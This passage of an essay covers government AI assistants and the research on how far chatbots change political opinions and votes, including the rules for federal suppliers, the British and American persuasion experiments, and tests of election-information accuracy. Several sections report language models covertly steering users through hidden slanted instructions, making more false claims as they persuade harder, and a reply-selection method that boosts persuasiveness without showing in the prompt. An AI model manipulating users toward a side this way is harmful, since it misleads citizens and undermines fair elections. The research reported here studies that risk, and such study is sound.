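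In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that turned the principles into requirements for suppliers. An agency must obtain the supplier's acceptable-use policy, a technical description of the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. It can also ask for more detail about training and testing. Under the order, a supplier that fails to comply may lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

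America.gov's first answers about the 2020 election followed the truth-seeking principle. It is less clear whether the later refusals broke it, because a refusal contains no false statement. More importantly, the principles govern the model that a company supplies, so the company has not broken its contract if GSA adds a partisan instruction to a neutral model. The supplier also gives its documents to the agency, not the public. The rules may therefore protect a government from a supplier's politics, but they do little to protect citizens from partisan advocacy by the government.

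They could even introduce a political lean. The New Republic cites a warning from the Brennan Center, a legal institute, that such a vague standard is a constant threat and leads companies to comply more than they must. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to four technology companies because their chatbots, asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism, had put Trump last. A company that wants federal contracts might train its model to avoid such answers without any official telling it to. However, the ratings by 10,000 Americans give a government some reason to worry about what it is buying.

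The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a related policy in July 2026. Under the draft, companies that steer their chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be deceiving consumers. The policy is aimed at companies, so it would not apply if a government gave its own assistant an undisclosed objective.

### Other state systems

Britain's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat similarly, using a commercial language model to answer questions from pages on the government's website, GOV.UK. Its January 2024 report on the first pilot found that nearly 70 per cent of users considered the answers useful. But the answers were not accurate enough for an official site, and a few contained invented information. Limiting an assistant to official pages therefore does not guarantee that it will report them correctly.

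When officials publish a minister's speech on GOV.UK, they normally cut the party-political passages and mark the cut. This is a useful safeguard, because an assistant that retrieves the speech works from text that a person has already screened for partisan advocacy. The site still contains policy advocacy, such as press releases in which ministers defend their decisions.

Governments also use AI to make material that everyone can see. In January 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security published a list of its AI uses, which includes Google's Veo 3 video generator and Adobe's Firefly as tools for public affairs work. The list does not identify the posts that staff made with them, but this matters less than it would for a chatbot because anyone can watch a published video.

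## How persuasive AI is, and what makes it so

Experiments with tens of thousands of people show that AI can shift political opinions in a few minutes, so a one-sided answer from a state assistant could change people's minds. The experiments also show which features make a system most persuasive, and personalization has a surprisingly small effect.

### The British experiments

In the largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average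 ratings afterwards.

The average effect across all the versions tested was 9.4 points. If the housing benefit were a typical issue in the study, people who would otherwise have rated it 40 would rate it about 49. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

Few tenants will spend nine minutes discussing housing policy with a government website, so the effect of reading a short text may be more relevant to state assistants. Participants who only read a 200-word persuasive text moved by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations moved participants about three points more, so reading a text achieved most of the effect of a conversation.

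When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. A message sent five weeks before an election could therefore still have some influence on polling day.

### Scale, training, instructions and personalization

The study's main purpose was to find out what makes a model more persuasive.

| What changed | Comparison | Change in effect (points) |
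|---|---|---|
| Model scale | Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | +1.6 |
| The developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.5 |
| Added training for persuasion, open models | With and without a second model that picks the most persuasive reply | +2.3 |
| Added training for persuasion, commercial models | The same | +0.6 |
| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence", in effect, against "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
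| Personalization | With and without information about the user | +0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, which each company trains in its own way, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5, which the researchers believed to be much larger.

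The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the 3.5-point gap in persuasiveness between them most likely comes from OpenAI's post-training. A supplier's routine update could therefore make a state assistant considerably more persuasive without any official asking for it.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference. In a more effective method, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, a second model predicted which one would change the user's mind most, and the user saw only that reply. With this method, a small open model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A government would not need a leading AI company's cooperation to build such a system, and the system prompt would not reveal that replies were being selected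 for persuasiveness.

Each prompt contained one of eight strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Human campaigners use moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing personal experiences. Both did worse than the basic instruction.

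The researchers tested three methods of personalization. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The other two added nine details, such as age, gender and party, and used all this information to train the model or to choose its replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, or about a twentieth of the total. The sample was large enough to show that this gain was real, but no method added more than one point in any of the studies.

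An earlier American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), also found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, although the much larger British study did find one.

### Why facts persuade

When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effects across the study.

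One explanation is that people have heard few of the arguments on most issues, so each new fact gives them another reason to reconsider. This fits earlier research on human campaigns, in which voters changed their views more when they learned about unfamiliar candidates. A long list of facts may also make a speaker seem knowledgeable, even if the listener never weighs the individual claims. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, because the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims.

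In a second set of experiments, the Canadian and Polish parts of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), some models argued for a candidate without using facts or evidence. In Canada, this reduced each model's effect from about five points to between two and two and a half. In Poland, the effect fell from about five points to 1.9 for one candidate and to almost nothing for the other. The missing facts may not account for the whole loss, because a model barred from mentioning facts could also be worse at conversation generally.

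This result is awkward for the rules on government communication, which tend to treat factual content as a sign that a message is information rather than campaigning. If an official tells an assistant to "explain our housing policy with facts and figures" and the facts all favour the policy, the instruction could make the answers more persuasive, even though the official might sincerely believe it makes them more neutral.

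### Persuasion and accuracy

Overall, the models in the British study were fairly accurate. The researchers used an AI model to check 466,769 claims, tested its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers, and classed 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But the versions that persuaded best tended to be less accurate:

- Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent.
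- GPT-4.5 dropped from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 in another.
- The newer GPT-4o, though more persuasive than the older one, made accurate claims less often, by about 13 percentage points.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because a model asked for 25 supporting facts runs out of good ones and starts to produce bad ones. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth.

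The researchers then estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personalization would raise the effect to 15.9 points on average, and to 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of that system's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent for the average version.

A ministry could avoid much of this inaccuracy by limiting its assistant to checked official pages. That would be worth doing, but it might not make the assistant much less persuasive, since true claims seem to persuade as well as false ones. Rand also warned, in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". The electoral answer to the tenant was misleading in this way because it left out the tax credit.

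Errors may also be more common on one political side. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, note that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. This was true in all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, although the researchers had told every model to stick to the facts.

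### Candidates and a ballot measure

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans hold a three-round conversation with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model which candidate each participant preferred, how likely they were to vote, and what they had written about an issue or character trait that mattered to them. They ran similar experiments with 1,530 people before Canada's 2025 federal election and 2,118 before Poland's presidential election.

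These experiments compared two opposing models with each other, not one model with no conversation. In the United States, people who talked to the pro-Trump model ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked to the pro-Harris model. The gap was about ten points in both Canada and Poland. Each model there moved people about five points from where they started, so ten points is roughly twice the effect of one chatbot.

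People who initially opposed a model's candidate shifted the most. *Studies* (2025), an AFP article in The Star, reports that Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model shifted by almost four points, and that opponents in Canada and Poland shifted by up to ten.

The effects were even larger on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked to a model in favour of the measure ended up 15 points more supportive than those who had a control conversation. This estimate comes from only 99 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from six to 24 points. Strong supporters moved about six points towards opposition after talking to a model that opposed the measure.

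The pattern makes sense if people are easier to persuade on subjects they have thought about less. By late 2024, most Americans had known about Trump for years, but few had considered how the state should regulate psychedelic mushrooms. People have probably also thought little about a housing benefit introduced last autumn. AI may therefore be most persuasive about policies, where the law gives many governments the most freedom.

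How much of the American effect lasted is less certain. The researchers contacted participants again more than a month later, and 84 per cent replied. People who had changed their minds straight after the conversation still showed about a third of that change, or a quarter if everyone who did not reply had returned to their original view. But when the researchers compared the two groups at follow-up, the difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from chance. They argue, using simulations, that this comparison would often miss a real effect that had faded. Their argument is reasonable, but the British follow-up is stronger evidence that opinions stay changed.

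### Newer models

The models in both studies are now old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 19,145 people. The issues were the US minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college tuition. The study measured the share of people who supported a policy, so its figures are not comparable with points on an opinion scale.

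In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. But participants also spent more time with the chatbots, since a typical conversation included 614 words from the chatbot. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and a video's was 5.9, though the video figure came from an earlier survey and the researchers had to adjust it.

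In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model, with an effect of 18.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 was the least, with 11.8. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 fell in between. America.gov uses both Gemini and Grok, so the same one-sided instruction might produce more persuasive answers for some users than for others.

Chen and colleagues gave chatbots the same instruction to rely on facts that the British researchers had used, and found that it did not make them more persuasive overall. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little but reduced GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not change minds more either. The largest shifts came when the chatbot urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, but chatbots may make such suggestions more often to people who already seem convinced.

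The evidence suggests that instructions strongly affect how persuasive a model is, and that the same instruction can have opposite effects on different models. More facts do not always make a model more persuasive, and a ministry could not tell how persuasive its assistant was by reading the prompt.

The models almost never refused to persuade people. Every chatbot in the first experiment agreed, and the researchers describe a single conversation in the second in which Claude declined and discussed both sides instead. Civil servants asked to do partisan work might well refuse more often.

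Human experts, too, may be less persuasive than these systems in written dialogue, as the title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) indicates.

### No test of a real state assistant

No published experiment appears to have measured how persuasive a real state AI assistant is, or how persuasive an AI conversation is when participants believe it comes from their government. The evidence comes from chatbots that researchers presented in surveys.

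An official label could make an AI more or less persuasive. People who trust a benefits office to calculate their payments correctly might also trust what it tells them about rents. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who generally trusted AI, though this was an exploratory analysis. In the American experiment, they told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) says participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the study's own description of its procedure is the better source. That description puts participants in a position similar to that of a tenant who expects impartial help from a ministry.

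On the other hand, people who dislike the government may discount what its chatbot tells them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive when people had reason to think it politically biased. Opponents of the government are the people whose views have the most room to shift in its favor, so this could considerably weaken a state assistant's effect.

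A warning may also help people resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views. A ministry is unlikely to put such a warning on a service it describes as neutral.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) varied who was speaking, but only between a human campaigner and a campaign's chatbot. Its British and American participants only imagined being contacted. The missing experiment would give people the same answer under the name of a ministry, a party or a private company, and it would be quite cheap to run.

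### Would it work outside a survey?

The participants were mostly paid volunteers from online panels, who may be more patient and more used to computers than other citizens. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted their results to match the British population by age, sex and education, the results barely changed. Their participants could have stopped after two turns for the same fee, but continued for seven on average. The make-up of the sample is therefore probably not the most serious problem.

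Getting people's attention is a bigger obstacle to persuasion. Outside a survey, people can close the chat window, and many would never start a conversation about politics. This is a serious problem for a party that wants voters to talk to its chatbot, but less of one for a government. People use a state assistant because they need information about their benefits, taxes or passports, and they read any political content along with the answer.

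Rival messages also weaken persuasion. In the experiments, one model argued without an opponent, while voters in a real campaign hear from parties, newspapers and friends. The Civic Party's public criticism of the housing benefit will reach some of the assistant's users, but it won't be a direct reply to the answers the assistant gave them in private.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, which found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money to charity. Its effects on people's opinions did not predict its effects on their actions, so an assistant that barely changes opinions could still change behaviour, and the reverse is also possible.

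### From opinions to votes

A five-point shift on a 0-100 scale may change the vote of someone who moves from 48 to 53, but someone who moves from 20 to 25 still prefers the same candidate. Stated vote choice is therefore a better starting point for estimating how many people would change their vote. After the American conversations, the share of participants who said they would vote for the model's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

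Suppose the country with the housing benefit has 20 million registered voters and a turnout of 70 per cent, so 14 million people vote. The governing party's gain in votes is the number of registered voters who receive one-sided answers, multiplied by turnout and by the change in vote choice. If every extra vote comes from the main opposition party, the governing party's lead grows by twice that gain.

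The table uses two values for the change in vote choice. The higher value, two points, is close to the immediate American result for Harris. The lower value, half a point, is what would remain if only a quarter of that effect lasts until polling day.

| Invented case | Voters who receive one-sided answers | Change in vote choice | Votes gained | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer in a hundred is partisan | 50,000 | 0.5 points | 175 | 350 |
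| All answers about housing are one-sided | 1 million | 0.5 points | 3,500 | 7,000 |
| Nearly all answers are one-sided, close to polling day | 4 million | 2 points | 56,000 | 112,000 |

In the first case, the assistant would almost certainly not affect the result. In the second, the lead changes by 0.05 per cent of all votes, which could decide a few very close local contests. In the third, it changes by 0.8 per cent, which is more than the margin of just under 0.6 per cent by which the Irish divorce referendum passed in 1995.

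The third case is pessimistic because it assumes an assistant that reaches a fifth of the electorate and argues as openly as the models in the experiment. The estimates for the first two may also be too high, because a sentence about housing in a benefits answer is a much weaker message than a conversation about whom to vote for. They could be too low if voters respond more strongly when their own money is involved, which these experiments did not test.

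An assistant's total influence depends as much on its reach as on its persuasiveness, and a government has more control over reach. It can make the assistant the main way to claim a benefit, and then even a small effect on each person adds up.

### What a ban on personalization would leave

The British results suggest that banning personalized political messages would, on its own, do little to limit AI propaganda. Removing personalization would have reduced the average effect from about 8.9 points to 8.5. Without personalizing messages, the ministry could still choose a more persuasive model, rewrite its instructions or select the most persuasive of 12 replies.

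The evidence that personalization adds little comes mostly from one large study. In Poland, Lin and colleagues also tested models without personalization. Removing it shrank the gap between the two sides by 1.6 points from about ten, but the estimate was so uncertain that personalization could have contributed none of the gap or more than half. Personalization may also affect turnout. The personalized model for Rafał Trzaskowski made his supporters more likely to say they would vote, while the version without personalization did not. His opponent's supporters showed no such pattern, so this could be chance.

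The experiments also defined personalization narrowly, as giving the model information about the user in advance or training it on such information. But any chatbot adapts to what a person types. If a tenant writes that their landlord has just raised the rent, the model can build its argument around that without a database. Some of the three-point advantage of conversation over a fixed text may come from this adaptation, which a ban on using personal data would not prevent. A ban broad enough to cover what users type would also stop the assistant from answering the tenant's question.

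None of the experiments gave a model the kind of data a government holds, such as a household's income and the exact amount it would lose under another party's plan. Telling someone "You would lose €140 a month" might persuade far better than an argument adjusted for age and party. Privacy and the state's power to choose who receives which message are also reasons to restrict its use of personal data, whether or not that data makes messages more persuasive. But a rule meant to limit persuasion would have to cover the assistant's instructions, training and selection of facts, even when every citizen receives the same answer.

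## Whether a chatbot can inform without steering

Most of the models in those experiments had instructions to persuade. A government could instead tell its assistant to be neutral and give it balanced documents to work from, in the hope that people would learn about policies without being pushed towards either side. An experiment in California came close to testing this.

### A chatbot built on the official voter guide

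California publishes an official guide to its ballot measures. For each measure, the guide contains an impartial analysis, arguments by supporters and opponents, and their rebuttals. The 2024 edition was 144 pages long. In *BallotBot* (2025), Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that answered questions by retrieving information from the guide.

The experiment included 1,463 Californian voters, each assigned to one of three measures: a higher minimum wage, wider local powers to control rents, or heavier penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half the participants could use the chatbot, and the other half had the same guide as a web page. In mid-October, participants took a quiz with their source open. A week later, they took a similar quiz without it. After election day, they reported whether and how they had voted.

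On questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, chatbot users got 89 per cent right, compared with 76 per cent for guide readers. Chatbot users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer to these questions. The groups did equally well on basic questions.

Some of this gain came from looking things up rather than learning them. About a third of the messages to the chatbot were quiz questions that participants had pasted in. A week later, the two groups scored the same. Lasting learning matters less for a state assistant, because a tenant who wants to know how much the housing benefit pays can ask again.

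Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. But only 913 people completed the third wave, and fewer than 270 reported a vote on any one measure. The intervals below are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Measure | Reported votes | Chatbot's effect on Yes votes (percentage points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher minimum wage | 262 | +1.0 | −10 to +12 |
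| Wider rent control | 218 | +8.6 | −5 to +22 |
| Heavier penalties | 240 | +9.0 | −3 to +21 |

The experiment therefore can't rule out a shift of ten points on any of the three measures. The left usually favours the first two measures and the right the third. If leftward and rightward shifts are counted as opposites, the three estimates almost cancel out, which is mildly reassuring, but the combined figure still has a margin of error of about seven points in either direction. Ruling out even a two-point effect would have required roughly 9,000 reported votes instead of 720.

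The experiment also compared two ways of reading the same guide, so it could not have detected bias in the guide itself. Such bias would have shifted both groups in the same direction. California reduces that risk by letting each side write its own arguments. A housing ministry's assistant would probably draw on the ministry's own pages, none of which the Civic Party wrote.

### Chatbots and search engines

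In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with search engines, which most people already use. They asked 1,147 people in the UK to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Participants then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again.

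Both the chatbot and search groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research improved people's judgement by 0.26, and using a chatbot added 0.02. The interval for the chatbot figure runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so the chatbot could have been anywhere from about 35% less effective than search to 50% more effective. Chatbot users also finished slightly faster. Taylor and Richey similarly found in *AI chatbots and political learning* that people in two American experiments learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google.

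The British researchers also measured political opinions. After doing research, people agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, whichever tool they had used. The estimated shift was 0.23, and the chatbot again added only 0.02, though with a fairly wide uncertainty interval. Perhaps the facts on these topics tended to support progressive views, or perhaps the sources people found were slanted; we can't tell which from the study. An ordinary web search would also fail a rule that a state assistant must never move opinion in a political direction.

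In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told a model to argue for one side or to flatter the user's existing views. Neither instruction made a detectable difference. This is surprising because instructed models strongly moved people in the larger persuasion experiments. The results may differ because these participants were checking factual claims on several topics instead of debating a single policy.

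### Deliberation as a benchmark

If learning about a subject can move opinions, regulators need a way to tell good influence from bad. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose using deliberative polls as the standard in *DeliberationBench*. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, and then take the survey again.

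The benchmark works in four steps:

1. Take proposals from past deliberative polls and record how far average opinion on each one moved. The researchers used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots.
2. Ask new participants to rate the same proposals, discuss them with a chatbot and rate them again. A control group talks to the chatbot about travel instead.
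3. Calculate the average change on each proposal after the chatbot conversations.
4. Check whether the proposals that gained support in deliberation also tended to gain it after the conversations.

Hewitt and colleagues found that the two sets of changes were positively correlated in a study of 4,088 participants and six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. The control group showed no such correlation, so the result came from discussing the proposals, not just from using a chatbot.

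The match was incomplete, because deliberation had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the chatbot conversations left the gap about the same. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may agree with their users too readily, whereas a citizen in a discussion group has to listen to people who disagree.

The benchmark assumes that deliberation changes minds for good reasons. This is plausible because participants hear both sides and can question experts, but whoever chooses the briefing material could influence their conclusions. The benchmark also assumes that the relevant facts have not changed since the poll, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A government is also unlikely to have a deliberative poll on a recent policy, such as a housing benefit introduced last autumn.

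A slanted state assistant could also pass the benchmark. The correlation covers all the proposals together, so an assistant could match deliberation on 60 of them and promote the government's position on the other five. Moving opinion in the right direction also doesn't prove that an answer was fair. If informed discussion would raise support for the housing benefit by two points, an assistant that concealed the official review's warning might raise it by six, and the benchmark would still count the direction as correct. The researchers say that a match does not show that the chatbot changed minds in the same way as deliberation, and they advise against training models to score well on the benchmark.

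### Slanted answers to plain questions

People can receive a political argument without asking for one. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a chatbot to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage or a wildlife law from 1900. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral. About 81 per cent of opening messages only asked what the subject was.

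Participants' opinions mostly moved towards the model's slant, even when that slant went against their own party. In a second task, participants divided a city budget. On average, Democrats who discussed it with the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5 points.

Participants who noticed the slant were influenced about as much as those who did not. An explicit warning seems to work better. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning made ChatGPT 28 per cent less persuasive, but people also kept more of their mistaken beliefs. If a ministry loses the public's trust by slanting some answers, people may stop believing its accurate ones.

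Fisher and colleagues gave their models an explicit slant. Many commercial models lean somewhat without being instructed to, and whether that lean affects users is less clear. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) picked models that leaned left or right on gun control, immigration, policing or taxes, and had 1,523 Americans discuss proposals with them for three minutes at a time. Some models had hidden instructions to argue for one side, while others only had to stay on topic.

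The models that answered naturally had no detectable effect on opinions. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, and the interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. By a rough conversion of their figures, an effect of one or two points remains possible. A hidden instruction to argue one side raised the effect by 10.6 points. A different model, told to present both sides, left opinions roughly where they would have been without a conversation.

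This is the best evidence that a state assistant could discuss policy without steering people, but a newer experiment suggests otherwise. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people in Britain, most of whom had a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. When the model had no assigned position, people still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on a 0-to-10 scale, compared with people who only recorded their own views. A model told to argue that feminism has gone too far moved people by almost the same amount, 0.38 points, in the other direction.

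The two results may be compatible. Aldahoul and colleagues asked only whether people supported or opposed a proposal, which can miss a small change in how strongly they feel, and their conversations were much shorter than Frantzi and colleagues'. Frantzi and colleagues tested one model on one subject, and good arguments for one side may be easier to find. A government could not assume from either experiment that its own assistant is neutral on housing.

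In the spoken conversations, when the model argued that feminism has not gone far enough, it addressed the reasons of 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it. When it argued the opposite, it did so for only 25 per cent and changed the subject more often. People still rated the two versions as about equally persuasive, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to find out whether a state assistant argues one side better than the other.

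### Wrong and outdated answers

An assistant can also affect an election by getting the voting rules wrong. In September 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a test of six chatbots in ten American states. The researchers collected 2,400 answers in English and Spanish. Most of the questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask, such as how to register or whether they could vote by mail.

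Twenty-nine per cent of the English answers to these ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. The 12 per cent that were outdated or wrong could have seriously misled a voter. Meta's chatbot twice gave election day as 4 November instead of 3 November. Every chatbot said in at least one language that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could invalidate a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

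The figures probably overstate the problem nationally, because the researchers chose several states whose rules had recently changed. They also asked each question only once in each language. Still, the best chatbot, GPT-5.5, gave complete and accurate answers in English 89 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the worst, so the choice of supplier matters.

Only 55 per cent of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71 per cent of the English ones, and most of the difference came from missing details such as deadlines or accepted forms of identification. None of this shows an intention to favour anyone, but the errors may still hurt one party more than another. If wrong deadlines kept 1,000 people from voting, 600 of whom supported one party and 400 its rival, the first party would lose 200 more votes than the second.

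A state assistant has an advantage here because the government can correct its own pages. Its errors are also harder to excuse, since official sites made up 60 per cent of the citations in answers to ordinary questions. de la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to remove old pages and PDFs that chatbots might mistake for current rules.

### Why zero effect is the wrong standard

Correct information can change votes too, and often should. Someone who supports rent control may vote against a measure after learning that it would do less than they had assumed. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, some of whom used a chatbot based on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election reference site. The chatbot users' chosen candidates matched their policy preferences more closely than those of people who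 used their usual sources. Some chatbot users presumably changed their minds about a candidate, as a good voter guide should allow.

Europeans have long accepted online questionnaires that match voters to parties, even though these tools affect how people vote. *The "opinion matching effect" (OME)* cites a review of 22 studies, covering more than 70,000 users in nine countries, which found that the questionnaires increased turnout and influenced which party people chose.

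A zero-effect standard would also let some dishonest assistants pass. Suppose support for the housing benefit falls by three points among tenants who learn of the second official review, which found landlords raising rents. An assistant would then fail the standard by reporting the finding and pass by hiding it. An assistant could also pass despite unfairly helping the government on housing and unfairly hurting it on taxes, if the two effects on the vote cancelled out.

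A better test is whether the assistant's content is selected in a way that helps one side. In the housing case, an outsider could list the relevant findings in the official documents and check whether the assistant mentions the good news more readily than the bad. The outsider would not need to prove that an official wanted the imbalance, because a model's training or a badly ranked set of documents can skew the selection just as effectively. Once the ministry knows about the imbalance, it is responsible for correcting it.

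A fair selection of facts reflects the weight of the evidence, even if that means giving one side more facts than the other. If four sound studies find that the benefit raises rents and one finds that it does not, an answer that cites one of each misrepresents the evidence. The Swiss requirement of completeness is closer to the right standard than a rule of equal space, though people will still disagree about which facts are relevant.

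A user's question can also make a reply one-sided. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically to stop a Republican candidate for mayor, and Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass. The voter had chosen the goal, so Claude was only partly responsible for the one-sided reply, but a state assistant should still decline to recommend a candidate. If a tenant asks for the main arguments against the housing benefit, however, the assistant should give them, and it should be just as willing to give the arguments in favour when asked.

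Measuring the effect on opinion is still useful as a warning. If tenants become ten points more favourable to the benefit after using the assistant, but only two points more after reading a summary that both parties accept as fair, someone should check whether the assistant's answers left out the review's warning or the tax credit. The gap alone would not prove that the assistant was campaigning, since its explanations might just be clearer than the summary.

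## What personal messages do to the rules

A government can help itself by choosing who receives its messages, even when every message is fair. Governments sent messages to selected groups, or directly to people's phones, before they had language models. Three of these campaigns led to rulings on quite different legal grounds.

### A WhatsApp letter in India

In March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent citizens a WhatsApp letter from Prime Minister Narendra Modi under the slogan Viksit Bharat ("Developed India"). The ministry said it had sent all the messages on 15 March, the day before India's pre-election code, the Model Code of Conduct, took effect. But people kept receiving the letter, and opposition parties complained of a "blatant violation" of the code, according to The Week's *Stop sending 'Viksit Bharat' messages to citizens* (2024). The Wire's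 *EC tells IT ministry to immediately stop sending Viksit Bharat messages* quotes the ministry as saying that "system architecture and network limitations" might have delayed some deliveries.

On 21 March the Election Commission of India (2024) ordered the ministry to make sure no more of the messages arrived during the election period, and to report back at once. The two-paragraph order applied according to the day a message reached a phone, not the day the ministry sent it. It doesn't discuss the letter's wording, the source of the phone numbers or the ministry's motives, because the commission didn't need to consider them. But the order came five days into the election period, contained no penalty and did nothing about letters that had already arrived.

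### The European Commission's advertisements

The European Commission has proposed a law against child sexual abuse material online. Critics call it "chat control" because they say it would let authorities scan private messages. The Commission's home affairs department promoted it with advertisements on X aimed at the Netherlands, and excluded users interested in certain keywords. The privacy group noyb, which complained about the campaign, says the keywords included Brexit, Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni, Alternative für Deutschland, "Christian" and #Qatargate.

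noyb concludes that the Commission wanted to reach liberal and left-wing users and leave out conservatives. An advertiser who merely wanted to avoid controversy might also exclude #Qatargate, the name of a corruption scandal, but would have less reason to exclude "Christian".

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, ruled against the Commission on 13 December 2024. EU law gives special protection to data about political opinions, and the Commission had neither the users' explicit consent nor any other legal basis for using such data. The supervisor also held the Commission responsible for the targeting, even though X's systems delivered the advertisements.

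The Commission received a reprimand but no fine, because it had already stopped the practice. The ruling came almost 13 months after the complaint, according to the timeline in noyb's *C073-01 European Commission*. A spokesperson called the campaign an effort "to raise awareness" of the proposal and said the Commission would assess the decision, Brussels Signal reported in *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024).

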